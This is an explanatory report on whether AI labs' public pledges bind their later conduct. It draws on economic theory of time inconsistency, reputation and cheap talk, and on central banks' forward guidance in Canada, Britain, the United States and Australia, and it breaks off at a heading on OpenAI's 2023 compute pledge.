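# When AI lab leaders' public statements bind their later conduct

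## Why promises about the future are hard to keep, and how economists test them

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, on research into how humans can keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. During those years, the same chips could also have trained and run products that earn money.

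Companies that develop the most capable AI models (labs) make many such pledges, meaning public statements about their own future conduct. Their leaders have said that the labs would stop training under stated conditions, refuse certain uses of their models, or slow down. A pledge binds if it changes what the lab does when keeping it puts the lab at a disadvantage. Keeping a pledge isn't enough to meet this standard, because the lab might have done the same thing anyway.

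Economists have studied a similar problem for fifty years. Central banks try to shape expectations by talking about what they will do, and lenders, employers and workers have to decide whether to believe them.

### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that wants exactly what its citizens want, faces no dispute over the goal, and knows what its actions will do. They found that such a government generally gets a worse result if it chooses afresh in each period whatever looks best, which economists call discretion, than if it fixes a plan and sticks to it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explained that this surprised people because citizens' complaints are easy to understand under a greedy despot or when citizens have conflicting goals, but here all the households have the same tastes.

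In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government announces that it will build no levees. People expect it to give way once there are houses to save, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. Unlike the announcement, a law against building on the plain would have produced the outcome that everyone preferred at the start.

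The general argument needs only two periods. In period 1, citizens make a decision, such as whether to build, save or sign a wage contract, that depends on what they expect the government to do in period 2. A government planning in advance considers both the direct effect of its period-2 policy and how the expectation of that policy affects citizens' earlier decision. By period 2, citizens have already made that decision, so a government that recalculates considers only the direct effect and will usually choose a different policy. The old and new plans are the same only if citizens' earlier decisions do not respond to expected policy, or if changes in those decisions do not affect welfare.

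A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but no longer the best to carry out when the time comes. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to their Nobel prize, works through an extreme example, a tax on capital. Before people have saved, a sensible government promises a moderate tax, because a high one would discourage saving. After they have saved, the capital is there whatever the tax, so taxing it does no further damage and reduces the need to tax work. If the government needs enough money, the best rate at that point is 100%. People foresee this and save nothing. The government then has to raise all its revenue from labour at a higher rate, and its citizens are worse off than if it could have bound itself to the moderate tax.

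A speaker can mean a promise sincerely, learn nothing new, and still find it best to break it, because nothing makes the person who decides later count the benefits that the promise brought earlier. Kydland and Prescott insisted that the problem "is not due to myopia", since the policymaker in their model weighs the entire future. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that it does not come from unforeseen shocks either.

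### A model with numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem in a form simple enough to work by hand. A central bank chooses inflation, π, after people have already formed their expectation of it, πᵉ. Inflation is costly. But inflation that takes people by surprise has benefits: it can bring unemployment down for a while, and it shrinks the real value of the government's debts. The bank's loss in each period, which it wants to make as small as possible, is

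(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a measures how much inflation hurts and b how much a surprise helps. (In the original, b varies from period to period; a fixed value is enough here.)

Under discretion the bank takes πᵉ as given. One more point of inflation then costs aπ and gains b, so it stops at π = b/a. People can do this sum too. They expect b/a, the surprise disappears, and the bank is left with inflation that buys nothing. Had it been able to commit itself, it would have chosen zero. And if people believed in zero, it could cheat them by choosing b/a after all. Take a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percentage points, so that b/a is 4%:

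| Outcome | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss (formula) | Loss (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0% | 4% | −b²/2a | −8 |
| Commitment | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | 4% | 4% | b²/2a | 8 |

Cheating is the best of the three for the bank, and even for the public in this model, but it works only if people do not expect it. The temptation to cheat makes a promise of zero inflation hard to believe, which pushes everyone towards the worst row.

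Barro and Gordon examined whether fear of losing trust can make the bank keep its word. They assumed that people believe the bank's announced rate for this period if last period's inflation was what they expected. If it was not, people expect the discretionary 4% for one period, after which the bank regains its reputation. Reputation here means other people's belief, based on past conduct, that the speaker keeps its word.

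Now suppose the bank has announced zero inflation. If it cheats, it gains 8 immediately but loses 8 in the next period, when it would otherwise have lost nothing. The bank gives the next period a weight of δ, which is below 1, so that loss counts for only 8δ, which is always less than the gain. One period of lost trust therefore cannot enforce a promise of zero inflation, however patient the bank is.

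It can enforce a less ambitious one. For an announced rate π, the gain from cheating is (a/2)(b/a − π)² and the discounted penalty is δ(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]. As the announced rate rises from zero the gain falls quickly and the penalty hardly at all, until they meet at

π* = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With b/a at 4% and δ = 0.9, the lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is about 0.21%. With δ = 0.5, it is 1.33%. Losses per period are 0.02 and 0.89, compared with 8 under discretion. Even a fairly weak penalty therefore achieves most of the benefit of full commitment, provided the speaker promises no more than the penalty can enforce.

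In the formula, the lowest inflation rate that the bank can credibly promise rises when a surprise becomes more valuable (a higher b) or the future counts for less (a lower δ). Barro and Gordon expected both in wartime. In a version where the bank can see b before it acts, it benefits from keeping inflation low in ordinary times, even when that is painful, so that it has credibility to use up in an emergency.

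The results depend heavily on the assumption that punishment lasts one period. If trust came back instantly, there would be no penalty and only discretion would survive. If it never came back, the bank would be weighing a gain of 8 today against a loss of 8 in every later period, and in this example even zero inflation would hold for any δ of at least one half. The arrangement fails if everyone knows which period is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that period, so the bank will certainly cheat then. Keeping its promise in the period before would therefore gain it nothing, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An end that could come at any time is less damaging and has the same effect as a lower δ.

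### A condition for other promises

Strip out inflation and a short rule of thumb remains. Let g be the one-time gain from breaking a pledge, and v what it is worth, per period, to have people believe the speaker. If a breach destroys belief for good, the speaker gives up v in every later period, which adds up to δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, or δv/(1 − δ). The pledge survives on reputation alone if

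g ≤ δv/(1 − δ)

With g = 10 and v = 2, the right-hand side is 18 at δ = 0.9, so the pledge holds, but it drops to 8 at δ = 0.8, and the pledge fails. The threshold is δ = g/(g + v), which is about 0.83 here.

Small changes in the circumstances can determine whether the pledge holds. If δ stays at 0.9 but people eventually forgive a breach, their distrust must last at least eight periods to outweigh the gain of 10. If instead the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each period for unrelated reasons, the effective δ drops to 0.81, the penalty falls from 18 to about 8.5, and the pledge fails. It also fails if outsiders have only an even chance of ever finding out about the breach, because the expected penalty is then 9.

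The economists who developed this theory were writing about governments and central banks. Applying the condition to AI labs is this report's own illustration, and no lab's accounts list g or v. For a lab, g might be the computing power freed for products, or the months gained on a competitor. The value v might come from researchers willing to join, customers who trust the product, and governments that leave more to the company's own judgement. A close rival raises g. Leaders who think the next two years will decide the whole contest have, in effect, a low δ. The condition shows which facts to look for when judging whether a pledge was credible, but it cannot settle the question for any particular pledge.

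The theory also faces objections within monetary economics. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, reviewed the first generation of these models and thought it premature to conclude that reputation had solved the problem. His main complaint was that they allow too many outcomes. In the model above, any inflation rate between π* and b/a can be an equilibrium (a situation in which everyone's expectations are correct and nobody gains by acting differently), and other lengths or severities of punishment allow still more. Nothing in the models explains why millions of people who never confer should settle on the favourable one, so in Rogoff's words they "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem".

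He also described what happens when the public cannot tell bad faith from bad luck. In a model by the economist Matthew Canzoneri, people see the inflation rate but cannot see whether the bank caused it deliberately or misjudged the demand for money. They withdraw trust whenever inflation passes a certain threshold. The bank never cheats, and everyone knows this, but people still punish it from time to time because otherwise the threat of punishment would not deter cheating. When outsiders cannot observe whether a pledge was kept, reputation still works, but it works badly, and outsiders sometimes punish those who kept their word.

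### When nobody knows what kind of speaker is talking

So far we have assumed that the public knows exactly what the bank wants, but people usually have to learn this from what they see. Backus and Driffill (1984) modelled credibility this way in *Inflation and Reputation*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1985, using methods that game theorists had devised to study how firms deter competitors. Barro (1986) gives an easy-to-follow version in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*.

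There are two types of policymaker. One has truly bound itself to zero inflation. The other has not, and minimises its losses as before. From outside they look the same. Each time people see zero inflation they raise their estimate, α, of the chance that they are dealing with the committed type, according to Bayes' rule:

new α = α / [α + (1 − α)p]

where p is the probability that an uncommitted policymaker would also have held inflation at zero. If p is 1, so that impostors behave perfectly, good conduct carries no information and α does not move.

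The uncommitted policymaker has a reason to play along, since people's low expectations are valuable to it, and a reason to stop before the end, since a reputation is worthless once there is no future left to use it in. Take a term of ten periods, a discount rate of 10% (a δ of about 0.91), a starting belief of 10%, and b/a at 4% again. As long as nobody has yet seen any inflation, Barro's formulas give the following path:

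| Period | Belief that the policymaker is committed | Chance that an uncommitted one still behaves | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 10% | 56% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 17% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 30% | 35% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 55% | 0% | 1.8% |

For six periods, sincere and insincere policymakers act alike, so the public can't tell from a long clean record which type it has. Even a small chance that a policymaker is sincere is enough to make an insincere one keep the promise. After the six periods, insincere policymakers start to be tempted to break it. Policymakers who still keep it gain credibility, but expected inflation doesn't change, because the growing likelihood that an insincere policymaker will break the promise offsets the public's growing belief that the policymaker is sincere. Barro called this finding puzzling.

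The sincere policymaker delivers zero inflation when people expect 1.8%, and because inflation is below expectations, employment and output fall. Backus and Driffill concluded that a government's attempt to lower inflation may likewise cause a recession, even if every price is free to adjust, because people do not yet believe in the attempt.

According to Rogoff, whether a sincere speaker can prove its sincerity faster depends on what that sincerity consists of. If the committed type can only produce zero inflation, it has to wait. If it is a person who dislikes inflation more than others do, then, as John Vickers showed, it may be able to prove its sincerity sooner by pushing prices down for a while, which is so painful that an impostor would rather give itself away than do the same.

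A poor reputation can also keep a well-meaning government from acting prudently. In *Debt Inflation and Government Reputation* (2024), the public believes a prudent government is imprudent. To rebuild trust, the government would have to cut inflation sharply. While people still expect high inflation, that would mean high real interest rates and growing debt. The harm may outweigh the benefit, in which case the government does best to behave much like an imprudent one.

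### Cheap talk

In the models described so far, the policymaker doesn't need to say anything, and announcements are only a label for what people expect. The theory of cheap talk is about the statements themselves, when making them does not directly change anyone's payoffs, including the speaker's.

In the standard model, by Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. Their interests overlap without being identical. In equilibrium the sender never reveals the exact truth. It reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

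A made-up example shows where the ranges come from. Suppose a lab knows how good its safeguards are on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The public wants its trust in the safeguards to match their true quality, but the lab wants that trust to be 0.1 higher. The public can't rely on an exact report, because it knows a lab at 0.5 would claim 0.6. But two crude messages, "weak" and "strong", can be credible if they divide the scale at 0.3. The public then assumes the midpoint of whichever range the lab reports, 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A lab at exactly 0.3 would like the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the messages. Every lab below 0.3 prefers "weak" and every lab above it prefers "strong", so no lab has a reason to lie. If the lab wanted 0.25 or more extra trust, no message could carry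 any information.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, covers the two extreme cases, which are easier to analyze. If the speaker and listener want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. If their interests are exactly opposed, no equilibrium leaves either side better off than if the messages were meaningless. An equilibrium with meaningless messages always exists, because a listener who ignores all messages gives the speaker no reason to choose them carefully.

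*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie, as the two ends of a continuum. A lab's pledges could fall anywhere along it. A vague statement of intent in an interview is close to pure cheap talk, while a published figure that an auditor can check is much closer to verifiable disclosure.

### Forecasts and promises

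Forward guidance is a central bank's public statements about its future interest rates. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) divided it into two kinds, and the names have stuck. In Delphic guidance, the bank forecasts its own actions but doesn't promise them. The name refers to the oracle's forecasting, not its ambiguity. In Odyssean guidance, the bank promises to follow a course of action even if it later becomes unattractive. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer for the Sirens when he heard them.

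Central bankers have no way to bind themselves to an Odyssean promise. When the time comes to keep it, the promise has already had its good effects, and both the bank and the public would prefer to forget it, which is time inconsistency again. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the bank can rely only on its reputation for accuracy and honesty.

The same sentence can often be read as either a forecast or a commitment. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said that it anticipated exceptionally low rates until "late 2014", and readers could not tell whether it was making a gloomy forecast or promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. The difference matters because good economic news would cancel a forecast, whereas a commitment would start to bind the committee when that news arrived.

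Campbell and colleagues tried to tell Delphic from Odyssean guidance by studying how professional forecasters reacted to it. If the Federal Reserve unexpectedly signals higher rates and forecasters take this as a pure change of policy, they should expect a weaker economy, with higher unemployment and lower inflation. But in data from February 1994 to June 2007, forecasters responded to such signals by lowering their unemployment forecasts and raising their inflation forecasts. Evidently they thought the Fed had seen signs of strength that they had missed, and so treated its guidance as at least partly Delphic. In a later test, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) attributed these reactions almost entirely to Delphic guidance, though much of the movement in interest-rate markets on announcement days remained unexplained,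 and some of that could have been Odyssean.

Another of their results shows why it is risky to judge promises by conduct. Between 1996 and 2007, what markets expected the Federal Reserve to do a year ahead differed from a simple rule for setting interest rates by a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points. Campbell and colleagues pointed out that the Fed would look this predictable whether it had bound itself to the rule or had made no commitment and was just acting as it always does.

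### What an announcement can add

*Forward Guidance* (Bassetto, 2019) examines what announcements add to reputation. It uses a version of Barro and Gordon's model in which the central bank can send any message it likes before people form their expectations. It proves that if the bank knows nothing the public doesn't, the set of payoffs it can reach in equilibrium is the same with messages as without them.

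His example has a bank with an inflation target of 2% that is always tempted to overstimulate the economy. In one equilibrium, the bank makes a textbook Odyssean promise by announcing 2% in every period. People believe its announcements as long as it has never broken one, but if it ever does, they expect inflation of over 40% from then on. In another equilibrium, the bank never speaks. People expect 2% as long as they have always had 2%, and expect over 40% if they ever get anything else. Inflation, the temptation and the punishment are the same in both. Everyone could work out in advance what the bank would announce, so it might as well stake its credibility directly on what it does.

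The proof has two steps. First, sending messages doesn't rule out any outcome the bank could achieve in silence, because people may ignore them. Second, messages don't make any new outcome possible. When both sides know the same facts, a message can only help them coordinate, and any random signal that everyone sees would do that equally well.

The theorem depends on the bank knowing nothing that the public does not, and Bassetto spent most of the paper on what happens when the bank does have private information. Communication can then lead to better outcomes, at least if the bank is patient enough. If the bank has better information about the economy, it should publish that information directly, since a statement about future policy is a roundabout way to convey it. If the private information is about the bank's own aims or beliefs, people care about it only because it helps them predict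 what the bank will do, so a statement about future policy gives them what they need.

Credibility limits how precise such a statement can be. In a numerical example, the bank's true target is 1.5%, 1.75% or 2.5%, and only the bank knows which. If the bank puts enough weight on the future, it can credibly reveal the exact figure. If it puts somewhat less weight on the future, it can reveal the target when it is 2.5%, but otherwise can only say that it is one of the two lower figures, much as in the cheap-talk example. If it puts even less weight on the future, it cannot say anything useful. Guidance therefore depends on credibility the speaker already has and does not create more.

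Labs do have private information about what their unreleased models can do, how well their safeguards work, and how much their leaders care about a risk when addressing it conflicts with revenue. A pledge may therefore tell outsiders something true about a lab's intentions without binding it, because the lab would have acted the same way without the pledge. The theorem also concerns the whole set of possible equilibria, and Bassetto does not try to explain which of them people settle on, which was Rogoff's coordination problem. A pledge with a number and a date might help people coordinate by giving employees, journalists and officials the same standard for what counts as a breach. This is plausible, but none of these models proves it.

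### Four questions to ask of a pledge

The theory suggests what to ask in each case before concluding that a lab kept or broke its word.

1. Was it a forecast or a promise? "We expect to" and "we will" have different consequences when circumstances change, and a lab that revises a forecast has broken nothing. Where the wording leaves it open, the conditions attached to the statement, and how the lab's leaders talked about it at the time, are the best guide.

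2. Did a moment come when keeping it was costly? In Barro's model the sincere and the insincere behave identically until the temptation grows large. Years in which a pledge cost nothing are weak evidence in its favour.

3. What did the lab do? This sounds like the easy one, but many pledges concern things that outsiders cannot see, such as how a company divides up its computing power. Then the evidence is the word of the lab or of people who have left it.

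4. Would it have done so anyway? Nobody observes the world in which the lab kept silent, so the answer is always an inference. It can draw on how the lab behaved before it made the pledge, on what competitors did that had made none, on the reasons that people inside gave when they took the decision, and on whether anything changed once the lab had dropped the pledge.

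## What happened when central banks promised future interest rates

Central banks usually fight a recession by cutting the short-term interest rate they control. When that rate is already near zero, they can't cut it much further, but they can say they will keep it there. Mortgages and business loans run for years, so their cost depends on where people think the short-term rate is heading. If people believe rates will stay low, borrowing becomes cheaper today.

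During the recovery, a central bank that has promised low rates is tempted to raise them too soon, the reverse of the temptation in Barro and Gordon's model. In *Guidance*, a December 2012 speech, Bank of Canada governor Mark Carney explained that such a promise has less effect from the start if investors doubt that a bank with an inflation target will keep rates low once inflation rises above the target.

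### Canada, 2009

On 21 April 2009 the Bank of Canada cut its rate to 0.25%, which it considered the lowest workable level. It said that, "conditional on the outlook for inflation", the rate "can be expected to remain at its current level" through June 2010. That reads like a forecast, but in the headline of the same press release the bank "commits to hold" the rate (Bank of Canada 2009).

The bank also backed the statement by starting to lend to financial institutions for six and twelve months at between 0.25% and 0.5%. If it had raised its rate early, it would have been left with loans at the old rates. Carney later put these lending programmes at almost $30 billion. Gregory Klump, chief economist of the Canadian Real Estate Association (CREA), took the statement as giving a firm date. In CREA's *Bank of Canada cuts interest rates for last time in April*, he said the bank had "removed any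 guesswork" about when rates might start to rise.

A year later, in April 2010, the economy was recovering faster than the Bank of Canada had projected, and core inflation had been somewhat higher. The bank withdrew the commitment that month and raised the rate to 0.5% on 1 June, a month before the stated date (Bank of Canada, 2010). According to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca, Carney told MPs that withdrawing the commitment had removed some stimulus, even with so little time left, because market rates adjusted as soon as expectations did.

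Ending the commitment early seems to have done the bank little harm. Schembri and Globerman (2024), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance*, judged that the bank had largely fulfilled its conditions, including the timing. (Schembri became a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada after 2009 and served until 2022.) But the condition gave the bank wide discretion. It had promised to keep the rate low only as long as its inflation target required, and it alone judged when the outlook had changed enough. It never had to hold the rate below the level the target required, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have.

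It is also unclear how much the commitment moved markets. *Evaluating the Effect of the Bank of Canada's Conditional Commitment Policy* (He, 2010) estimates how Canadian interest rates moved with inflation and unemployment from January 1991 to March 2009, then simulates how rates would have moved afterwards if that pattern had continued. Over the following year, the actual rate on one-year Treasury bills averaged about 0.76 percentage points below the simulated rate. In the United States, where the Federal Reserve had said only that rates would stay low for "an extended period", the gap was 0.21 points.

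The effect looks sizeable, but the estimate was very uncertain. Canadian rates stayed within the range that contained 90% of the simulations, and were below the 70% range in only three months. The finding was, in He's words, "not statistically strong". An earlier study by Chehal and Trehan compared the policy rates that markets expected in the two countries and concluded that the Canadian announcement had only a passing effect. Carney's 2012 speech cited He's paper as evidence of success and left out the caveat.

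### Britain, 2013

Carney became governor of the Bank of England in July 2013. On 7 August the Bank of England (2013) announced that its rate-setting committee "intends not to raise Bank Rate" from 0.5% until unemployment, then close to 8%, had fallen to 7%. Any of three "knockouts" would cancel the guidance:

- the committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months' time;
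- people's expectations of medium-term inflation were no longer well anchored;
- the bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a serious threat that regulators could not contain by other means.

The bank promised not to raise rates at least until unemployment fell to 7%, and did not say what it would do afterwards. In the explanation published in Business Insider's *LIVE* (2013), it stressed that 7% was not a target for unemployment and that it would not automatically raise rates at that point.

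Many people took the Bank of England's guidance as more definite than it was. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, changed "intends not to" to "will not consider" in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013). In its November minutes, the Bank of England (2013) noted that most respondents to a Reuters survey expected interest rates to rise within two quarters of the threshold being reached. They were treating the threshold as a rough date for a rise, though it set only a minimum wait.

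The guidance was meant to hold down market interest rates, but rates rose in the weeks after the announcement. In its September minutes, the Bank of England (2013) pointed to rising American yields and strong British data. It also acknowledged that some investors might have expected a lower unemployment threshold or less restrictive knockouts. Those investors would have learned from the guidance that rates might rise sooner than they had thought.

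Unemployment then fell much faster than the bank had forecast, dropping below 7% in February 2014, six months after the announcement. The committee said in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) that the guidance had "ceased to apply". It still saw room to wait before raising interest rates, because the economy had spare capacity and productivity had barely improved. Its new guidance referred to that spare capacity, which is much harder to measure than unemployment. Johnstone (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that analysts found the policy confusing.

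Bank Rate didn't rise until November 2017, after a further cut in 2016. The Bank of England had therefore kept its word, but it had not wanted to raise rates during the six months the guidance applied. The main drawback was a loss of clarity, because the unemployment threshold was easy to check but turned out to be a poor guide to when the bank would act.

### The United States, 2012 and 2020

The Federal Reserve first gave its guidance as dates, saying in August 2011 that its rate would probably stay exceptionally low at least until mid-2013. It moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012 and to mid-2015 that September. The January statement left readers unsure whether they were getting a forecast or a promise. The Fed replaced each date with a later one well before it arrived, so none became uncomfortable to keep. Schembri and Globerman report that Charles Evans, who then headed the Federal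 Reserve Bank of Chicago, later doubted that the public would have kept believing the mid-2013 date if inflation and growth had picked up in 2012.

In September 2012, the Fed came closer to making a real promise. It said it expected to keep policy loose "for a considerable time after the economic recovery strengthens", which meant waiting past the point when it would normally tighten.

In December 2012 the Fed replaced the date with economic thresholds, saying it would keep its rate near zero "at least as long as" unemployment was above 6.5%, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed well anchored. In March 2014, with unemployment close to the threshold, it dropped the numbers and said that rates might need to stay unusually low even after unemployment and inflation were near the levels it wanted. It first raised rates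 in December 2015, long after unemployment had fallen below 6.5%. As in Britain, the bank kept to its condition but had little reason to break it.

The guidance of September 2020 was riskier. The Fed said it would hold its rate until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was "on track to moderately exceed" 2% for some time. It gave no number for maximum employment. Inflation above 2% would not release the Fed from this guidance unless employment had also recovered, whereas high projected inflation alone would have released it from the 2012 guidance.

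In December 2021 American consumer prices were 7% higher than a year earlier, but the Fed was still keeping its promise to hold its rate until it judged that employment had reached its maximum. It didn't raise the rate until March 2022. Schembri and Globerman cite the economist Lawrence Summers, who complained that the Fed felt constrained to follow policies it had promised even when later events made them unwise.

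If Summers was right, the Fed's guidance made it wait longer to raise rates than it otherwise would have, which makes this the best example of binding guidance among the four banks. But for much of 2021 Fed officials also expected inflation to fall by itself, so they might have waited just as long without the guidance.

### Australia, 2020–2022

The Reserve Bank of Australia made a forecast that people took for a promise, and alongside it a commitment that it abandoned.

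In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate, the cash rate, to 0.25%. It said it would not raise the rate until there was progress towards full employment and it was confident that inflation would stay within its 2–3% target. It later attached dates to these conditions. In October 2020 the governor, Philip Lowe, said he did not expect a rise "for at least three years". In February 2021 the board thought the conditions would not be met "until 2024 at the earliest", and in July it described this as its "central scenario". When a journalist called the statement a pledge, Lowe answered, "I haven't pledged anything".

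People still remembered the date, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA’s Approach to Forward Guidance* acknowledged was easier to understand and remember than a set of economic conditions. When the bank raised the cash rate on 3 May 2022, some twenty months before 2024, many people thought it had broken a promise. By the bank's own account, its condition had been met because inflation was above the target range and likely to persist, and labour costs were rising faster. On this reading, the bank kept its promise but its forecast was wrong. This reading is convenient for the bank, which was judging its own conduct, but the bank did admit to "considerable reputational damage".

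The bond-yield target is harder to defend. In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia promised to hold the yield on a three-year government bond at around 0.25%, buying bonds whenever the yield rose too far. It later moved the target to a bond maturing in April 2024 and lowered it to 0.10%. According to the bank's *Review of the Yield Target*, most investors took this as a strong commitment that would last until the bond matured or the bank moved the target to a later bond. The bank had said it would end the target before raising the cash rate, but it had not described any other early exit. In March 2021 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, said, "We are not considering removing the target".

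At first investors believed the bank's promise. The three-year yield fell by 0.24 percentage points on the day of the announcement, though the bank announced other measures at the same time and could not separate their effects. For long periods the bank didn't need to buy any bonds to keep the yield down.

In early 2021 the economic outlook improved and investors began to expect a rate rise before 2024. The bank bought A$7 billion of bonds in late February. It also raised the fee it charged investors to borrow the target bond, in stages from 0.25% to 1%, which made betting against the target more expensive. These measures held the yield on that one bond, but other three-year rates, which banks use to price their loans, drifted up. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that the target's effect on borrowing costs had become "super narrow".

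On 27 October 2021, new figures showed inflation at 3%. The bank then stayed out of the market while it waited for its next board meeting, and investors took this as a sign that the target was over. Between Thursday morning and Friday's close, the yield rose from 0.24% to 0.77%. The board abandoned the target on 2 November.

The bank had spent about A$36 billion on bonds to support the target, and estimated that the purchases would eventually cost it A$1–2 billion. It described the exit as disorderly and thought the experience could make similar commitments less effective in future. Hamilton, in *The curious case of RBA forward guidance*, wrote that attacks on the bank's credibility had also strengthened calls for an independent review. Schembri and Globerman think the delay in raising rates contributed to the government's decision not to reappoint Lowe.

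The yield target made it difficult for the bank to revise the date as the economy improved. If the cash rate could rise in 2023, a bond that paid 0.10% until April 2024 was a poor investment, so an earlier date would have undermined the target. The board also considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but decided against it partly because it feared this would "muddy" the message and weaken the policy. So the bank got some of the benefit of a promise from a statement it regarded as a forecast.

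### Guidance after the inflation of 2021–22

Other central banks gave guidance during the pandemic as well, and most were slow to react when inflation rose. Schembri and Globerman's account allows a rough comparison:

| Central bank | Guidance during the pandemic | First rise |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Rate fixed for 12 months from March 2020, then a published forecast | October 2021 |
| Britain | No rise until clear progress on spare capacity and 2% inflation | December 2021 |
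| Canada | No rise until spare capacity is used up, with a projected date | March 2022 |
| United States | No rise until maximum employment and inflation on track to exceed 2% | March 2022 |
| Australia | No rise until inflation is sustainably at 2–3%, not expected before 2024 | May 2022 |
| Euro area | Rates low until the inflation outlook reaches the target | July 2022 |

New Zealand's central bank made a firm commitment, let it lapse after a year, and was then one of the first to raise rates. Canada's central bank, like Australia's, combined a condition with a date, but it presented the date as part of its latest projection and changed it when the projection changed. In October 2020 it expected the condition to be met in 2023. By April 2021 it had moved the date to the second half of 2022, and by October to the middle of 2022. In January 2022 it declared the condition met.

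The order of the table fits Schembri and Globerman's argument that rigid guidance delayed some central banks in raising rates. Two members of the European Central Bank's governing council also said that guidance might have committed the bank to low rates for too long. But six cases are weak evidence, and the countries' circumstances differed. When Australian inflation reached 3% in September 2021, American inflation was already above 5%, so the Australian bank had less reason to hurry. Canada's central bank was willing to revise the date in its guidance, but inflation there still peaked at 8.1% in June 2022.

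Several central banks became more cautious about forward guidance. In November 2021, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said he could imagine giving none at all (Bruce and Schomberg, 2022). His deputy Ben Broadbent saw value in explaining how the bank would respond to economic news, but warned against guidance that people might take as a promise. In *Reliable partners*, Broadbent (2022) stressed that the path of interest rates depends on how the outlook changes. When the European Central Bank raised its rate by half a point in July 2022, officials said their earlier statements about low rates were no longer "useful".

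The Reserve Bank of Australia went back to short-term guidance without dates, and it sometimes gives no guidance. It hasn't ruled out stronger guidance when rates are near zero again, but it would prefer to tie that guidance to conditions rather than dates and would keep any timeframe short.

Schembri and Globerman view guidance more favourably. They think it should be the first choice when rates can't be cut further, because a central bank can withdraw it quickly and, unlike large bond purchases, it doesn't risk losses on the bank's accounts. Guidance does avoid those losses, but the Australian case shows that withdrawing it can damage a central bank's reputation.

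### Dates, conditions and ambiguity

On balance, the research surveyed in the Reserve Bank of Australia's review favours tying guidance to economic conditions rather than dates, because such guidance holds up better when the economy changes and so causes fewer credibility problems. Dates can be more powerful, particularly when interest rates are near zero, because everyone understands them. When a central bank gives both, the media and markets tend to focus on the date. One study by Coibion and colleagues found that guidance about interest rates changed households' expectations for longer than guidance about the economy did.

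Schembri and Globerman describe a trade-off between impact and flexibility. A longer and firmer commitment lowers market rates more, but is more likely to become the wrong policy before it ends. The gain from a longer commitment is also limited. Several studies in the Australian survey found larger effects on short- and medium-term rates than on long-term ones, which the bank took as a sign that credibility doesn't extend very far into the future.

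A central bank can ease the trade-off by making a firm commitment for a short time and then deciding again, as New Zealand did. The Australian bank had a similar experience with its main bond-buying programme, which ended smoothly. It committed to purchases in fairly short phases and explained beforehand what would influence each decision.

A condition on a promise should be something outsiders can check and should closely track what the bank cares about. Britain's 7% unemployment threshold was easy to verify but didn't measure how much spare capacity was left. Australia's requirement that inflation be "sustainably" on target was closer to what its central bank cared about, but outsiders couldn't tell when it had been met. The bank tried to clarify this by talking about wage growth, and many commentators concluded that it had a wage target of 3%. In retrospect, it would have preferred a simple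 promise not to raise rates until inflation was between 2% and 3%. Outsiders can check such a promise, and the bank can still wait longer before raising rates.

Researchers disagree about how often such guidance is a real commitment. Schembri and Globerman class most of the guidance in these episodes as Odyssean, but Moessner, Jansen and de Haan (2017), in *Communication about Future Policy Rates in Theory and Practice*, found that central banks rarely make true Odyssean promises. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as such a promise. Many statements qualify if firm language is enough. A stricter definition requires the bank to have agreed to keep rates low even after it would rather raise them. The Fed's statements of September 2012 and September 2020 come close to meeting it, as does the Australian yield target, which failed within days of coming under serious pressure.

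Ambiguity made these statements more effective at first but more damaging later. Lowe insisted that he had pledged nothing, but this did not protect him because his bank kept repeating the year. A speaker who means a forecast does better to say what would change the date each time they mention it, and to revise it publicly as soon as the forecast changes. Doing so weakens the statement's effect, which the Australian board understood when it chose to keep the message simple.

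## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety research

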